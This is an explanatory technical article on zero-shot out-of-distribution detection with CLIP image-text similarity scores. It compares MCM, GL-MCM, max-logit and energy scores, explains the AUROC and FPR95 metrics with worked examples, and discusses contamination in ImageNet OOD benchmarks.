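# Zero-shot out-of-distribution detection with image-text similarity scores

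## The task of zero-shot out-of-distribution detection and how it is measured

An image classifier assigns each image a label from a fixed list, even when none fits. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of identifying the images that fit none of the labels, so that the system can abstain, ask a human or fall back on a safe option. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models*, credit Hendrycks and Gimpel with introducing the term in 2016. For some years afterwards, nearly every detector started from a classifier trained on labeled images of the classes on its list.

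Zero-shot out-of-distribution detection uses no in-distribution (ID) images for training. The user provides the names of the ID classes, and a pretrained image-text model measures how well each image matches each name. A score computed from these matches determines whether the image belongs to any of the classes. "Zero-shot" refers only to the ID classes, because the model has already been trained on a great deal of other data.

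### CLIP and zero-shot classification

Most of this work uses CLIP, an image-text model that OpenAI published in 2021. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (Miyai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reviewed papers from leading conferences up to June 2024 and found few that used other image-text models.

CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder, two neural networks that turn pictures and text into vectors of the same length (512 numbers in CLIP-B/16, 768 in the larger CLIP-L/14). In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), Radford and colleagues at OpenAI trained both networks from scratch on 400 million image-text pairs to predict which caption goes with which image.

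Each training step takes a batch of $N$ pairs, encodes all the images and all the captions, and computes the cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two vectors) of every image with every caption. Of the resulting $N^2$ numbers, only $N$ belong to true pairs. For image number $n$, with vector $v_n$ and true caption vector $t_n$, the loss is

$$\ell_n = -\log \frac{e^{\cos(v_n,\,t_n)/\tau}}{\sum_{m=1}^{N} e^{\cos(v_n,\,t_m)/\tau}}$$

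This is a multiple-choice question with $N$ captions as the options. The loss is small when the true caption has a much higher similarity than the others, and a second term does the same for each caption against all the images. The temperature $\tau$, a small positive number, sets how much a given difference in similarity affects the loss. Over many batches, training pulls matching vectors together and pushes mismatched ones apart, so it is called contrastive. Training uses no list of classes, so anyone can supply one afterwards.

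To classify an image $x$ into $K$ classes, one wraps each class name in a short prompt such as "this is a photo of a dog", encodes the prompts, and computes the cosine similarity $s_i(x)$ between the image and each prompt $i$. The class with the highest similarity wins. A softmax, the same exponentiate-and-normalize step as in the loss, converts the similarities into numbers that sum to one:

$$p_i(x) = \frac{e^{s_i(x)/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{s_j(x)/\tau}}$$

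Zero-shot classification works surprisingly well. *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations* (Ming, Cai and colleagues, 2022) reports that CLIP-L/14 reached 73.28% accuracy on the 1,000 everyday classes of ImageNet-1k, a standard collection of labeled photographs, without training on any of them. A linear probe, which is a linear classifier trained with ImageNet labels on CLIP's frozen image features, reached 84.12%.

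A zero-shot classifier picks one of the listed classes even when none of them fits the image. Ming and colleagues illustrate this with a photograph of a tree that is classified as a bird from a list of animals. Suppose the list is dog, bird and cat, and the similarities are 0.17, 0.19 and 0.16. (These numbers are invented but realistic, since CLIP's similarities mostly fall between 0.1 and 0.3.) All three are mediocre, but bird's is the highest, and at a temperature of 0.01, the value that the released CLIP models use for classification, the softmax gives bird a probability of 84%. That figure is only bird's share among the three names, because the softmax divides all of the probability among the listed classes and leaves none for "none of these".

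### What counts as out-of-distribution

The field got its name when "the distribution" meant the training data. Miyai and colleagues summarize the conventional definition of an OOD image as one that comes from a different distribution than the training set. They also cite a definition from the earlier survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), which counts as OOD whatever the model cannot, or is not meant to, generalize to. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) gives a formal definition in which, roughly, one distribution is OOD with respect to another if nearly all of its probability lies where the other has almost none. For example, a picture of a car is OOD with respect to a dataset of labeled animals.

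None of this carries over well to CLIP. Its 400 million captioned training images certainly include trees, so the tree is not outside the training data in any useful sense. CLIP can also recognize the tree, since adding "tree" to the list would very likely fix the answer. Miyai and colleagues therefore define an OOD image for CLIP-like models as one that belongs to none of the class texts the user provides, regardless of the pretraining data. Ming and colleagues had used the same criterion two years earlier.

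Under this definition, whether an image is OOD depends on the list of classes. A photograph of a tree is OOD for a list of animals and ID for a list of plants, so a user can change the right answers by editing the list, without changing the model. Only the subject of the picture counts. If dogs are on the list, Zhang and colleagues treat a blurry photograph of a dog as ID and call the change in appearance covariate shift, as opposed to semantic shift.

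The old definitions tied OOD, however loosely, to the inputs on which a model was likely to fail, and the new one loses that connection. A rare breed that CLIP recognizes badly is ID if its name is on the list, and a detector that accepts it is correct even if the classifier then names the wrong breed. So a CLIP-based detector is meant to flag images of classes missing from the user's list, but it may not flag images of listed classes that CLIP didn't learn well.

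Images with several objects need a further rule. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) counts an image as OOD only if it contains no object from any ID class, even in the background. This strict rule causes problems for the benchmarks below.

### The decision rule and the classical scores

Every detector in this field comes down to a score $S(x)$ and a threshold $\lambda$:

$$\text{accept } x \text{ as ID if } S(x) \ge \lambda, \text{ otherwise reject it as OOD}$$

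If the detector accepts the image, the classifier's top class becomes the prediction. What separates one method from another is the choice of $S$.

Four classical scores, which use no text, recur throughout the literature. For a classifier with ID classes $1,\dots,K$, let $f_i$ be the logit (the output before softmax) for class $i$, and let $z$ be the feature vector that feeds the last layer.

Maximum softmax probability (MSP) is the classifier's own confidence in its top class:

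$$S_{\text{MSP}} = \max_i \frac{e^{f_i}}{\sum_j e^{f_j}}$$

The energy score sums over all the logits instead, at a temperature $T$ that is usually 1:

$$S_{\text{energy}} = T \log \sum_i e^{f_i/T}$$

Adding the same amount to every logit leaves MSP unchanged and raises the energy score by exactly that amount, so energy keeps information about overall strength of response that MSP discards. (The energy of the original formulation carries a minus sign. Detectors flip it so that higher means more ID.)

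The Mahalanobis score treats each class as a Gaussian cloud of features, with mean $\mu_c$ for class $c$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$ that all classes share. It is the negative distance to the nearest cloud, after allowing for the clouds' shape:

$$S_{\text{Maha}} = -\min_c\, (z-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu_c)$$

The nearest-neighbor score drops the Gaussian assumption and measures how far $z$ lies from its $k$-th closest ID training feature $z_{(k)}$, with all vectors scaled to length one:

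$$S_{\text{KNN}} = -\lVert z - z_{(k)} \rVert_2$$

These scores require different data. MSP and energy need a classifier trained with ID labels. Mahalanobis needs labeled ID images to estimate the means and the covariance, and Ming and colleagues point out that inverting the covariance matrix takes a lot of computation and becomes inaccurate when there are few images and many classes. Nearest neighbor needs ID images but not labels. CLIP can avoid these requirements because the text vector of a class name can stand in for the class mean. Maximum concept matching (MCM), which Ming and colleagues propose, is MSP with CLIP's image-text similarities in place of the logits.

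### AUROC and FPR95

Two numbers dominate the results tables, and a small example shows what they measure. Suppose a detector gives these scores to ten ID and ten OOD images:

| Images | Scores, highest first |
|---|---|
| ID | 0.95, 0.91, 0.88, 0.84, 0.80, 0.77, 0.71, 0.66, 0.58, 0.35 |
| OOD | 0.74, 0.62, 0.55, 0.47, 0.41, 0.38, 0.30, 0.24, 0.19, 0.12 |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, equals the probability that a random ID image scores higher than a random OOD image. There are 100 ID-OOD pairs here. Six ID images score higher than the OOD image at 0.74, eight score higher than the one at 0.62, nine score higher than each of the next four, and all ten score higher than each of the last four. That makes 6 + 8 + 36 + 40 = 90 pairs in the right order, for an AUROC of 90%. Random guessing would give 50%.

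FPR95 is the share of OOD images accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of the ID images, so lower is better. With ten ID images, accepting at least 95% means accepting all ten, which puts the threshold at 0.35. Six of the ten OOD images score above that, so FPR95 is 60%. If we rejected the ID image that scores 0.35 and set the threshold at 0.58, only two OOD images would pass. That one ID image raises the error from 20% to 60% but barely changes AUROC. With thousands of images, no single one matters this much, but FPR95 still depends heavily on the lowest-scoring few percent of ID images.

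AUROC and FPR95 can rank detectors in opposite orders. Huang and Li (2021), in *MOS*, tested older detectors on photographs of textures. Mahalanobis had a worse AUROC than energy (72.10% against 75.79%) but a much better FPR95 (52.23% against 80.87%).

FPR95 also depends on which class a paper treats as positive. Most papers in this area treat ID as positive, as above. Zhang and colleagues treat OOD as positive, so their FPR95 is the share of ID images wrongly rejected when the threshold detects 95% of the OOD images. In the example, detecting all ten OOD images requires a threshold just above 0.74. Four ID images fall below it, so FPR95 is 40%, compared with 60% when ID is positive. AUROC is the same under both conventions.

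Neither metric accounts for how common OOD images are. Suppose our example detector, with its FPR95 of 60% and a threshold that rejects 5% of ID images, processes 1,000 images, ten of which are OOD. It will reject about 50 ID images and four OOD ones, so more than 90% of the images it rejects will be ID.

A zero-shot detector needs no ID images for training, but it does need a modest sample of them to set the threshold $\lambda$, which complicates the label "zero-shot". Ming and colleagues choose $\lambda$ so that a high fraction of ID data, for example 95%, scores above it. A user who has only class names can rank images from most to least ID-like but has no principled way to choose a threshold. Reusing a threshold from another task is also risky, because the largest softmax probability over $K$ names is always at least $1/K$. A score of 0.05 is therefore impossible with ten names but may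 be a confident match with a thousand. AUROC needs no threshold, and FPR95 sets its threshold from the ID test images, so neither metric reveals the need for ID images to set a threshold in practice.

Zhang and colleagues note that earlier work tuned hyperparameters on the test images. To avoid this, they hold out 5,000 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, along with 1,763 OOD images, for tuning.

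### The ImageNet-1k benchmark and its contamination

Most of the main results in this literature come from one benchmark that Huang and Li built in 2021. Until then, researchers had mostly tested on small datasets with tiny images and few classes, and Huang and Li showed that the results did not hold at larger scale. On ImageNet subsets, the FPR95 of MSP rose from 17.34% with 50 classes to 76.94% with all 1,000. Their benchmark uses ImageNet-1k's classes as ID and draws OOD images from four other collections, limited to categories they judged absent from ImageNet-1k. Papers usually report the unweighted average over the four.

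Bitterwolf and colleagues later checked whether the images in a dozen OOD datasets, including three of Huang and Li's four, are OOD. They counted how many of 400 random images from each dataset show an object from an ImageNet-1k class, leaving out unclear cases.

| OOD set | What Huang and Li took from it | Images | Share with an ID object (Bitterwolf and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 110 plant classes | 10,000 | 2.5% |
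| SUN | 50 nature scenes, such as forest and iceberg | 10,000 | no figure |
| Places | 50 scene categories | 10,000 | 59.5% |
| Textures | the whole set | 5,640 | 25.6% |

Some of the overlap is in the labels. Places has the categories "hayfield" and "cornfield", and ImageNet has "hay" and "corn". The rest is incidental, such as a plane in a picture of the sky or a zebra as the example of a striped texture. SUN covers much the same kinds of scene as Places, so it probably overlaps with ImageNet too. Li and colleagues (2025) still describe the four sets as rigorously filtered so that no samples overlap with the ID classes, which is wrong for at least Places and Textures.

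The errors add noise and also penalize the better detector. Bitterwolf and colleagues give the example of an image of a desert road with a pole beside it. A strong classifier recognizes the pole, an ImageNet class, and confidently accepts the image, which the benchmark counts as a mistake. A weaker classifier misses the pole, gives the image a low score and gets credit for a correct rejection. When they removed the contaminated images from their Places sample, the false-positive rate fell by 19.6% for MSP and 26.3% for Mahalanobis, which widened the gap between the two.

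A detector that accepts 95% of all images containing an ID object and rejects every truly OOD image would have an FPR95 of about 56.5% on Places, because an estimated 59.5% of Places images contain an ID object. Huang and Li's own detector scored 49.54%, which is better than this ideal. The comparison is rough, since the contamination estimate rests on 400 images and a plane in the background is harder to recognize than one that fills the frame. Still, a very low FPR95 on Places partly reflects the rejection of images that do contain an ImageNet class, so the iNaturalist results are more trustworthy than the average over the four datasets.

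A second complaint about the benchmark is that it is too easy. Miyai and colleagues observe that plants and landscapes are far in meaning from most of ImageNet's classes, and newer work often splits ImageNet itself into ID and OOD classes to get harder cases. For instance, Ming and colleagues made a ten-class list that includes a Swiss mountain dog and a twenty-class counterpart that includes a timber wolf. Researchers call OOD images near-OOD when their classes are close in meaning to the ID classes, and far-OOD when their classes are distant.

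Papers differ on which datasets are near-OOD and which are far-OOD. Zhang and colleagues group OOD sets by meaning for small datasets. They found ImageNet's classes too varied for this, so they grouped its OOD sets by how poorly existing detectors performed on them, which puts iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O in far-OOD. Li and colleagues, who group by similarity of meaning, list iNaturalist and OpenImage-O as near-OOD.

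The near-OOD group of Zhang and colleagues contains two datasets of very different quality, NINCO and SSB-hard. NINCO is the replacement set that Bitterwolf and colleagues built. It has 5,879 images in 64 classes, and they inspected every image by eye for ImageNet objects. SSB-hard is far larger, with 49,000 images in 980 categories from the full ImageNet collection, but 41.6% of the images in the sample that Bitterwolf and colleagues inspected contained an ID object.

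## Maximum concept matching, a score from class names alone

Ming and colleagues proposed maximum concept matching (MCM), the simplest zero-shot score and a baseline in many later papers. MCM needs only the names of the ID classes, whereas earlier CLIP-based detectors also needed names for the OOD classes, which came from the user or a captioning model.

### The procedure

MCM starts with the steps of zero-shot classification, using the prompt "this is a photo of a ⟨name⟩" for each of the $K$ names. The text vectors of the prompts serve as class prototypes, the points in space that stand for the classes, and $s_i(x)$ is the cosine similarity between the image and prototype $i$. MCM then applies a softmax at temperature $\tau = 1$ and keeps the largest value:

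$$S_{\text{MCM}}(x) = \max_i \frac{e^{s_i(x)/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{s_j(x)/\tau}}$$

The detector accepts an image whose score reaches the threshold $\lambda$ and gives it the label with the highest cosine similarity. The text encoder processes the prompts only once per class list, so each new image needs one pass through the image encoder and $K$ dot products. The softmax doesn't change which class ranks first, so the labels are the same as those of ordinary zero-shot classification. With the smaller CLIP-B/16 model, the labels are correct for 67.01% of ImageNet-1k images.

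The one unusual choice is the temperature of 1, which is 100 times the 0.01 that CLIP uses to classify. In the earlier example of the tree photograph, bird got 84% at a temperature of 0.01, but it gets 33.9% at 1, barely more than an even three-way split. A photograph of a dog, with cosines of 0.28, 0.17 and 0.15 for dog, bird and cat, gets 36.1% for dog. Neither number is usable as a probability, but detection only requires the dog photograph to score higher than the tree photograph, as it does here.

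### What the score measures at temperature 1

Let $\bar{s}$ be the mean of the image's $K$ cosines, and let $d_i = s_i - \bar{s}$ be the amount by which name $i$ exceeds it. Subtracting the same number from every cosine leaves a softmax unchanged, so the $d_i$ can replace the $s_i$. CLIP's cosines lie close together, so the $d_i$ are small and $e^{d_i}$ is close to $1 + d_i$. The $d_i$ also sum to zero, so the denominator is close to $K$. This gives

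$$S_{\text{MCM}}(x) \approx \frac{1}{K}\left(1 + \max_i s_i(x) - \bar{s}(x)\right)$$

MCM at temperature 1 therefore ranks images by the gap between the best label's similarity and the average label's. With 100 classes and a gap of 0.10, the formula gives 0.011. Ming and colleagues read a threshold of about 0.011 off their score histogram for ImageNet-100, a random selection of 100 ImageNet classes, so their detector rejects an image when the gap is less than roughly 0.10. Because the threshold is rounded, any gap between 0.05 and 0.15 would fit it. A later experiment with 60 classes used a threshold of 0.0178, which corresponds to a gap of about 0.07.

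At other high temperatures, the gap is divided by $\tau$, which doesn't change the order of the images. This explains why Ming and colleagues found similar performance for every temperature between 0.5 and 100. In a follow-up, *How Does Fine-Tuning Impact Out-of-Distribution Detection for Vision-Language Models?* (2023), Ming and Li nevertheless write that the temperature needs tuning on the downstream dataset. Tuning probably matters little at temperatures of 1 or above. At 0.01, a gap of 0.10 becomes 10 and the approximation fails, so the score behaves differently.

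MCM compares the best-matching label with the average label, not with the runner-up. Suppose a photograph of a husky matches "husky" and "malamute" equally well. At a temperature of 0.01, the two names would split the probability and the score would drop to about one half. At a temperature of 1 and with a thousand names, a second good match barely moves the mean, so the score hardly changes. Ming and colleagues also tried a score based on the difference between the largest and second-largest cosines, which had an average FPR95 of 89.19% on the ImageNet-1k benchmark, against 42.74% for MCM. ImageNet has many dog breeds and other closely related classes, so the runner-up often scores nearly as high as the best match even when the image is clearly ID.

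Liang, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, turn the gap into an explicit score, LogitGap, defined as the largest similarity minus the mean of the others. Over all $K$ names, this equals the gap above multiplied by $K/(K-1)$, so it should rank images almost exactly as MCM does. Any real improvement has to come from their second step, which averages over only the best-matching fifth of the names. They argue that names unrelated to the image add noise, and that longer lists contain more of them. On three hard OOD sets for ImageNet-1k, the shortened average lowered FPR95 from 78.83% to 75.18%.

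The score is relative, so it is useless when the list has only one name. If a user looking for pictures of dogs supplies only "dog", every image scores exactly 1. With two names, the score depends only on the difference between their cosine similarities to the image, so an image that matches both names well can get the same score as one that matches neither.

### Results by list of classes

Ming and colleagues ran MCM with CLIP-B/16 on eight lists of in-distribution (ID) classes, each time using images from iNaturalist, SUN, Places and Textures as the out-of-distribution (OOD) data. The figures are averages over these four OOD sets.

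| ID list | Number of names | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Cars (car models) | 196 | 0.08% | 99.89% |
| ImageNet-10 | 10 | 0.33% | 99.78% |
| Oxford-Pet (cat and dog breeds) | 37 | 1.70% | 99.62% |
| Food-101 (dishes) | 101 | 1.86% | 99.43% |
| ImageNet-20 | 20 | 2.60% | 99.32% |
| CUB-200 (bird species) | 200 | 7.09% | 98.66% |
| ImageNet-100 | 100 | 32.58% | 94.48% |
| ImageNet-1k | 1,000 | 42.74% | 90.77% |

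Among the four ImageNet lists, the error rises with the number of names. But Stanford Cars has almost twice as many names as ImageNet-100 and an error four hundred times smaller, so the number of names can't fully explain the error.

A toy model shows how the length and breadth of the class list both matter. Suppose that an OOD image's cosines are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. The largest of 10 draws then lies about $1.5\sigma$ above the mean on average, the largest of 100 about $2.5\sigma$, and the largest of 1,000 about $3.2\sigma$. A longer list therefore gives the image more chances to match some name by luck. Breadth matters because it increases $\sigma$. For example, the names of 196 car models all match a photograph of a fern about equally poorly, so the cosines are low and close together. With a list of animals, tools, vehicles and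 landscapes, the cosines vary much more, and some name is likely to be fairly close to the fern.

Longer class lists also make some ID images harder to recognize as ID. Ming and colleagues observe that as the number of classes grows, some ID images have a lower maximum cosine similarity, and FPR95 is sensitive to these low-scoring images.

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models*, show how much MCM's FPR95 can change when two datasets swap roles. It was 2.50% with ImageNet-10 as the ID list and ImageNet-100 as the source of OOD images, and 60.00% with the roles reversed.

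The Stanford Cars result comes from an easy test, since plants, scenery and textures are very different from cars. It doesn't show whether MCM would flag a car model that is missing from the list, which is what a user with such a list would worry about. MCM would probably struggle with this. *A framework for benchmarking class-out-of-distribution detection and its application to ImageNet* (2023) points out that other butterflies also have a high cosine with "monarch butterfly" because they are butterflies. That study scored CLIP by its highest cosine and found that its advantage over other models shrank greatly as the OOD classes got harder.

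Jiang and colleagues reran MCM and closely reproduced the ImageNet-1k figures, with an average FPR95 of 43.93% and an AUROC of 90.82%. In the original run, FPR95 varied widely across datasets, from 30.91% on iNaturalist to 57.77% on Textures. The 44.69% on Places is again below the roughly 56.5% that an ideal detector would get on that contaminated set.

MCM does much worse on cleaner and harder OOD images. Liang and colleagues measured an FPR95 of 79.67% on NINCO, the hand-checked set that Bitterwolf and colleagues built, and an average of 78.83% over NINCO, ImageNet-O and ImageNet-OOD. With ImageNet-100 as the ID list, the average over the same three sets was 49.94%.

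MCM also performs significantly worse on ID images that look unusual, as Jiang and colleagues found when they replaced the ID photographs with versions of ImageNet whose images differ in appearance. They attribute the drop to CLIP's lower classification accuracy on such images, but a fall in the best cosine seems a more likely cause, since "this is a photo of a dog" is a poor description of a drawing of a dog. At temperature 1, confusion between similar classes lowers the score very little, as the husky example shows.

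### Larger encoders and more prompts

Switching to the larger CLIP-L/14 model lowered the average FPR95 on the ImageNet-1k benchmark from 42.74% to 38.17% and raised AUROC from 90.77% to 91.49%. Nearly all of the improvement in FPR95 came from the two scene datasets, SUN and Places, where it fell by about nine points each. It fell by only 2.5 points on iNaturalist and rose from 57.77% to 59.88% on Textures.

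Prompt ensembling gives a gain of similar size without a larger model. The user writes several templates, encodes each class name in all of them, and averages the text vectors into one prototype per class. Each template shifts the vector in an arbitrary direction, and averaging cancels part of that shift. Ming and colleagues used five templates: a photo, a blurry photo, a photo of many, a photo of the large, and a photo of the small ⟨name⟩. With CLIP-L/14, these lowered the average FPR95 from 38.17% to 35.23% and raised ID accuracy by about three points. The 80 templates that Radford and colleagues wrote for ImageNet did slightly worse at detection than these five. Ensembling adds no computation at test time, because the text vectors are averaged before any image arrives.

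### Hard tests: similar classes and misleading backgrounds

Ming and colleagues built two short class lists, ImageNet-10 and ImageNet-20, as a near-OOD test. ImageNet-10 includes warplane, Siamese cat, garbage truck and container ship. They chose the twenty classes of ImageNet-20 for their similarity to those in ImageNet-10, measured by distance in the WordNet dictionary. Examples are space shuttle, Arctic fox, steam locomotive and sailboat. FPR95 was 5.00% with ImageNet-10 as ID and ImageNet-20 as OOD, and 12.91% with the roles reversed.

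These are good results, but the tests are easier than they sound. The class lists are short, and a timber wolf differs more from a Swiss mountain dog than two dog breeds differ from each other. The second figure also varies between papers. Jiang and colleagues got 13.04% with the same setup, while Liang and colleagues got 22.60%. The AUROCs in the three papers differ by less than one point (98.09%, 98.09% and 97.17%), so the disagreement comes mostly from the few lowest-scoring ID images.

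The other hard test uses the Waterbirds dataset, which consists of bird photographs pasted onto land or water scenes. A classifier trained on it can learn to recognize the scenery instead of the bird. The OOD images, which Ming and colleagues call spurious OOD, have the same kinds of background but no bird, for example a boat on the water. MCM's FPR95 was 5.87%, against 39.57% for the softmax confidence of a linear probe that, unlike MCM, was trained on Waterbirds and its misleading backgrounds.

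Jiang and colleagues could not recreate this OOD set exactly because the original paper doesn't give the parameters for generating it. On their reconstruction, MCM had an FPR95 of 14.45% and an AUROC of 93.30%, compared with 5.87% and 98.36% in the original. MCM still looks fairly robust to backgrounds, but the original figures depend on a particular set of generated images.

### Images with several objects

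MCM compares each class name with one vector for the whole image, which CLIP computes as a weighted average of vectors from different regions. The weights don't depend on the user's list of class names, so if a photograph shows a small traffic light on a street full of people and cars, the street dominates the average. The cosine similarity for "traffic light" may then be too low for the image to pass, even though that name is on the list.

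Miyai, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *GL-MCM*, add a score from the individual regions. (Miyai also led the 2024 survey cited earlier.) CLIP's final projection into the space it shares with text is linear, so one can project each region's vector separately and skip the averaging. For CLIP-B/16, this gives a 14 × 14 grid of 196 patches, each with a vector $x_p$ that can be compared with the class names. The local score applies MCM to every patch and keeps the best result:

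$$S_{\text{local}}(x) = \max_{p,\,i} \frac{e^{s_i(x_p)/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{s_j(x_p)/\tau}}$$

GL-MCM, for global-local maximum concept matching, adds the two scores with a weight $w$:

$$S_{\text{GL-MCM}}(x) = S_{\text{MCM}}(x) + w\, S_{\text{local}}(x)$$

The temperature is again 1, so the first-order reading applies to both parts. GL-MCM adds how much the best label stands out in the whole image to $w$ times how much it stands out in the most distinctive patch.

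On the ImageNet-1k benchmark with CLIP-B/16 and $w = 0.5$, GL-MCM lowered the average FPR95 from 42.74% to 35.25%. The largest improvement was on iNaturalist, from 30.91% to 17.42%. The local score alone does poorly, with an FPR95 of 73.59%, because a single patch often shows too little of a large object, and a patch of background can resemble one of the listed classes. The global and local scores fail on different images, so their sum does better than either.

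To test images with several objects directly, Miyai and colleagues built ID sets from MS-COCO and Pascal-VOC, two collections of everyday scenes. They divided each collection's classes into ID and OOD and kept images that show one ID class and at least one OOD object. The table gives the average FPR95 over five OOD sets, with $w = 1$.

| ID set | MCM | Local score alone | GL-MCM |
|---|---|---|---|
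| MS-COCO (60 ID classes) | 73.96% | 65.30% | 62.21% |
| Pascal-VOC (14 ID classes) | 38.88% | 48.72% | 31.12% |

MCM has high error rates on MS-COCO, even though MS-COCO's class list is much shorter than ImageNet-1k's. Miyai and colleagues set thresholds at which MCM and GL-MCM accept about the same number of OOD images. At those thresholds, MCM accepted 3,247 of the 5,000 ID images and GL-MCM accepted 3,817. Traffic lights, which are usually small, accounted for 133 of the 570 extra images GL-MCM accepted.

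GL-MCM doesn't always improve on MCM. With MS-COCO as ID and texture images as OOD, it was worse than MCM (72.08% against 65.10%). On the ImageNet-1k benchmark, GL-MCM with a ResNet-50 CLIP encoder improved on MCM for textures but not for iNaturalist, whereas with CLIP-B/16 it improved for iNaturalist but not for textures. On the harder OOD sets of Liang and colleagues, GL-MCM's average FPR95 was 75.30%, only 3.5 points lower than MCM's.

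Whether GL-MCM's extra acceptances are correct depends on what the user wants. Miyai and colleagues give the example of ImageNet's "stretcher" class, where most pictures also show people. If "person" is not on the list, a rule that rejects any image containing an unlisted object would reject most stretcher images. Someone searching street photographs for traffic lights would want every image that contains one, but someone collecting clean training pictures of traffic lights would rather reject an image where the light is tiny and in the corner. Users can adjust the weight $w$ to favor either aim. In one example, with $w = 0.5$, a cradle that takes up a small part of its picture scores below a jacamar (a bird) that fills the frame, but with $w = 1$ the cradle scores higher.

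Bitterwolf and colleagues' rule counts an image as OOD only if it contains no ID object anywhere, which suits the person looking for traffic lights. GL-MCM doesn't fully satisfy that rule either. It rejects 62.4% of Places images, but only about 40% of Places images contain no ImageNet object. If that estimate is right, GL-MCM rejects at least a third of the Places images that do contain one.

The user also has to choose the weight. Miyai and colleagues recommend 0.5 when the ID object usually dominates the picture and 1 when it doesn't, and their experiments on the same benchmarks support both values. A user who has only the class names has no images for checking which case applies.

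## Max-logit and energy scores and the role of the softmax

MCM puts an image's cosines through a softmax and keeps the largest value. It isn't obvious why the softmax should be there, since the largest cosine already measures how well the best name fits. The max-logit score is simply that cosine:

$$S_{\max}(x) = \max_i s_i(x)$$

The energy score, applied to the same cosines, is

$$S_{\text{energy}}(x) = \tau \log \sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{s_i(x)/\tau}$$

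On long and varied class lists, max-logit and energy scores do much worse than MCM. Some images are fairly similar to every class name, and this general similarity raises their max-logit and energy scores, making them look ID. The softmax in MCM cancels it.

### Three scores on the same cosines

Suppose the list has three names, and an ID image has cosines of 0.26, 0.19 and 0.18 with them, while an OOD image has 0.27, 0.26 and 0.25. The ID image is clearly closer to one name than to the others. The OOD image is about equally close to all three, but its highest cosine is slightly above the ID image's.

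| Score | Temperature | ID image | OOD image | Higher score for the ID image? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max-logit | none | 0.260 | 0.270 | no |
| Energy | 0.01 | 0.260 | 0.274 | no |
| Energy | 1 | 1.309 | 1.359 | no |
| MCM | 0.01 | 0.999 | 0.665 | yes |
| MCM | 1 | 0.350 | 0.337 | yes |

An exact identity connects the three scores. Taking the logarithm of the MCM formula and multiplying by the temperature gives

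$$\tau \log S_{\text{MCM}}(x) = S_{\max}(x) - S_{\text{energy}}(x)$$

with energy at the same temperature as MCM. So MCM ranks images by max-logit minus energy, and the general level of the cosines cancels out. In the example, the OOD image beats the ID image only on this general level, with an average cosine of 0.26 against 0.21.

The energy score lies between the largest cosine and the largest cosine plus $\tau \log K$. At a temperature of 0.01, the excess over the largest cosine is at most 0.011 with three names but 0.069 with a thousand, which is large on the scale of CLIP's cosines. The excess is largest when many names match equally well, as they do for the OOD image. At a temperature of 1, energy is nearly $\log K$ plus the average cosine, so it ranks images by their average cosine, which MCM subtracts.

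### What happens without the softmax

Ming and colleagues reran their experiments with the max-logit score, again using CLIP-B/16 and averaging over the same four OOD sets.

| ID list | FPR95, MCM | FPR95, max-logit | AUROC, MCM | AUROC, max-logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Cars | 0.08% | 0.07% | 99.89% | 99.98% |
| Oxford-Pet | 1.70% | 0.14% | 99.62% | 99.95% |
| Food-101 | 1.86% | 2.37% | 99.43% | 99.28% |
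| ImageNet-10 | 0.33% | 2.22% | 99.78% | 99.46% |
| ImageNet-20 | 2.60% | 13.93% | 99.32% | 97.71% |
| ImageNet-1k | 42.74% | 69.08% | 90.77% | 83.59% |

On ImageNet-1k, dropping the softmax raises FPR95 by 26 points. The increase is largest on iNaturalist, from 30.91% to 61.66%, but max-logit's FPR95 is highest on Textures, where it classifies 86.61% of the OOD images as in-distribution. The number of class names can't be the whole reason, because dropping the softmax also makes detection much worse on ImageNet-20, which has only twenty. The softmax helps on all three ImageNet lists, which mix animals, vehicles and other things, but makes little difference or hurts on the lists that cover a single kind of thing.

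Oxford-Pet illustrates how max-logit can separate images that MCM cannot. Suppose the list contains three dog breeds. A photograph of a pug has cosines of 0.28, 0.26 and 0.25, since every breed name fits a dog fairly well, and a photograph of a beach has 0.15, 0.14 and 0.11. In both cases the highest cosine exceeds the average by 0.017, and MCM at temperature 1 gives both images 0.339. Max-logit gives them 0.28 and 0.15. When all the names belong to one domain, the average cosine measures whether the image belongs to that domain, and the softmax in MCM discards this information. With a list as varied as ImageNet's, a high average probably shows little more than that the image is similar to text in general.

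However, the advantage on Oxford-Pet depends on easy OOD images, since plants, scenery and textures are all far from cats and dogs. Images of an unlisted breed would have a high average cosine similarity, as images of the listed breeds do, so max-logit could separate the two only by their highest similarity.

For Food-101, removing the softmax lowers FPR95 on iNaturalist, SUN and Places but doubles it on Textures, from 4.04% to 8.33%, enough to make the average worse. Perhaps some close-ups of surfaces in Textures look a little like food.

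Ming and colleagues also tested two other measures of how uneven the cosines are on ImageNet-1k. The variance of the cosines had an FPR95 of 78.11%, and the negative entropy of the softmax had 92.37%. Variance depends on the spread of all thousand cosines, which can be wide for an OOD image even if no class name matches it much better than the others. At a temperature of 1, negative entropy should rank images almost exactly as variance does, because the entropy of a nearly flat softmax is close to $\log K$ minus half the variance. The gap between the two results suggests that the entropy score used a different temperature.

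Energy does no better than max-logit. Jiang and colleagues ran it without training on the ImageNet-1k benchmark and got an average AUROC of 79.57% and an FPR95 of 82.21%, compared with 90.82% and 43.93% for MCM. On each of the four OOD sets, energy's AUROC is lower than the one Ming and colleagues' ablation reports for max-logit, and Textures is again the worst, at 65.56%. This comparison is across two papers, but a lower AUROC is what one would expect from a score that adds a bonus when many class names match.

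### Why trained classifiers are different

The ranking reverses for an ordinary image classifier. The energy score beats the maximum softmax probability by a wide margin, even when the classifier is a linear probe on CLIP's image features.

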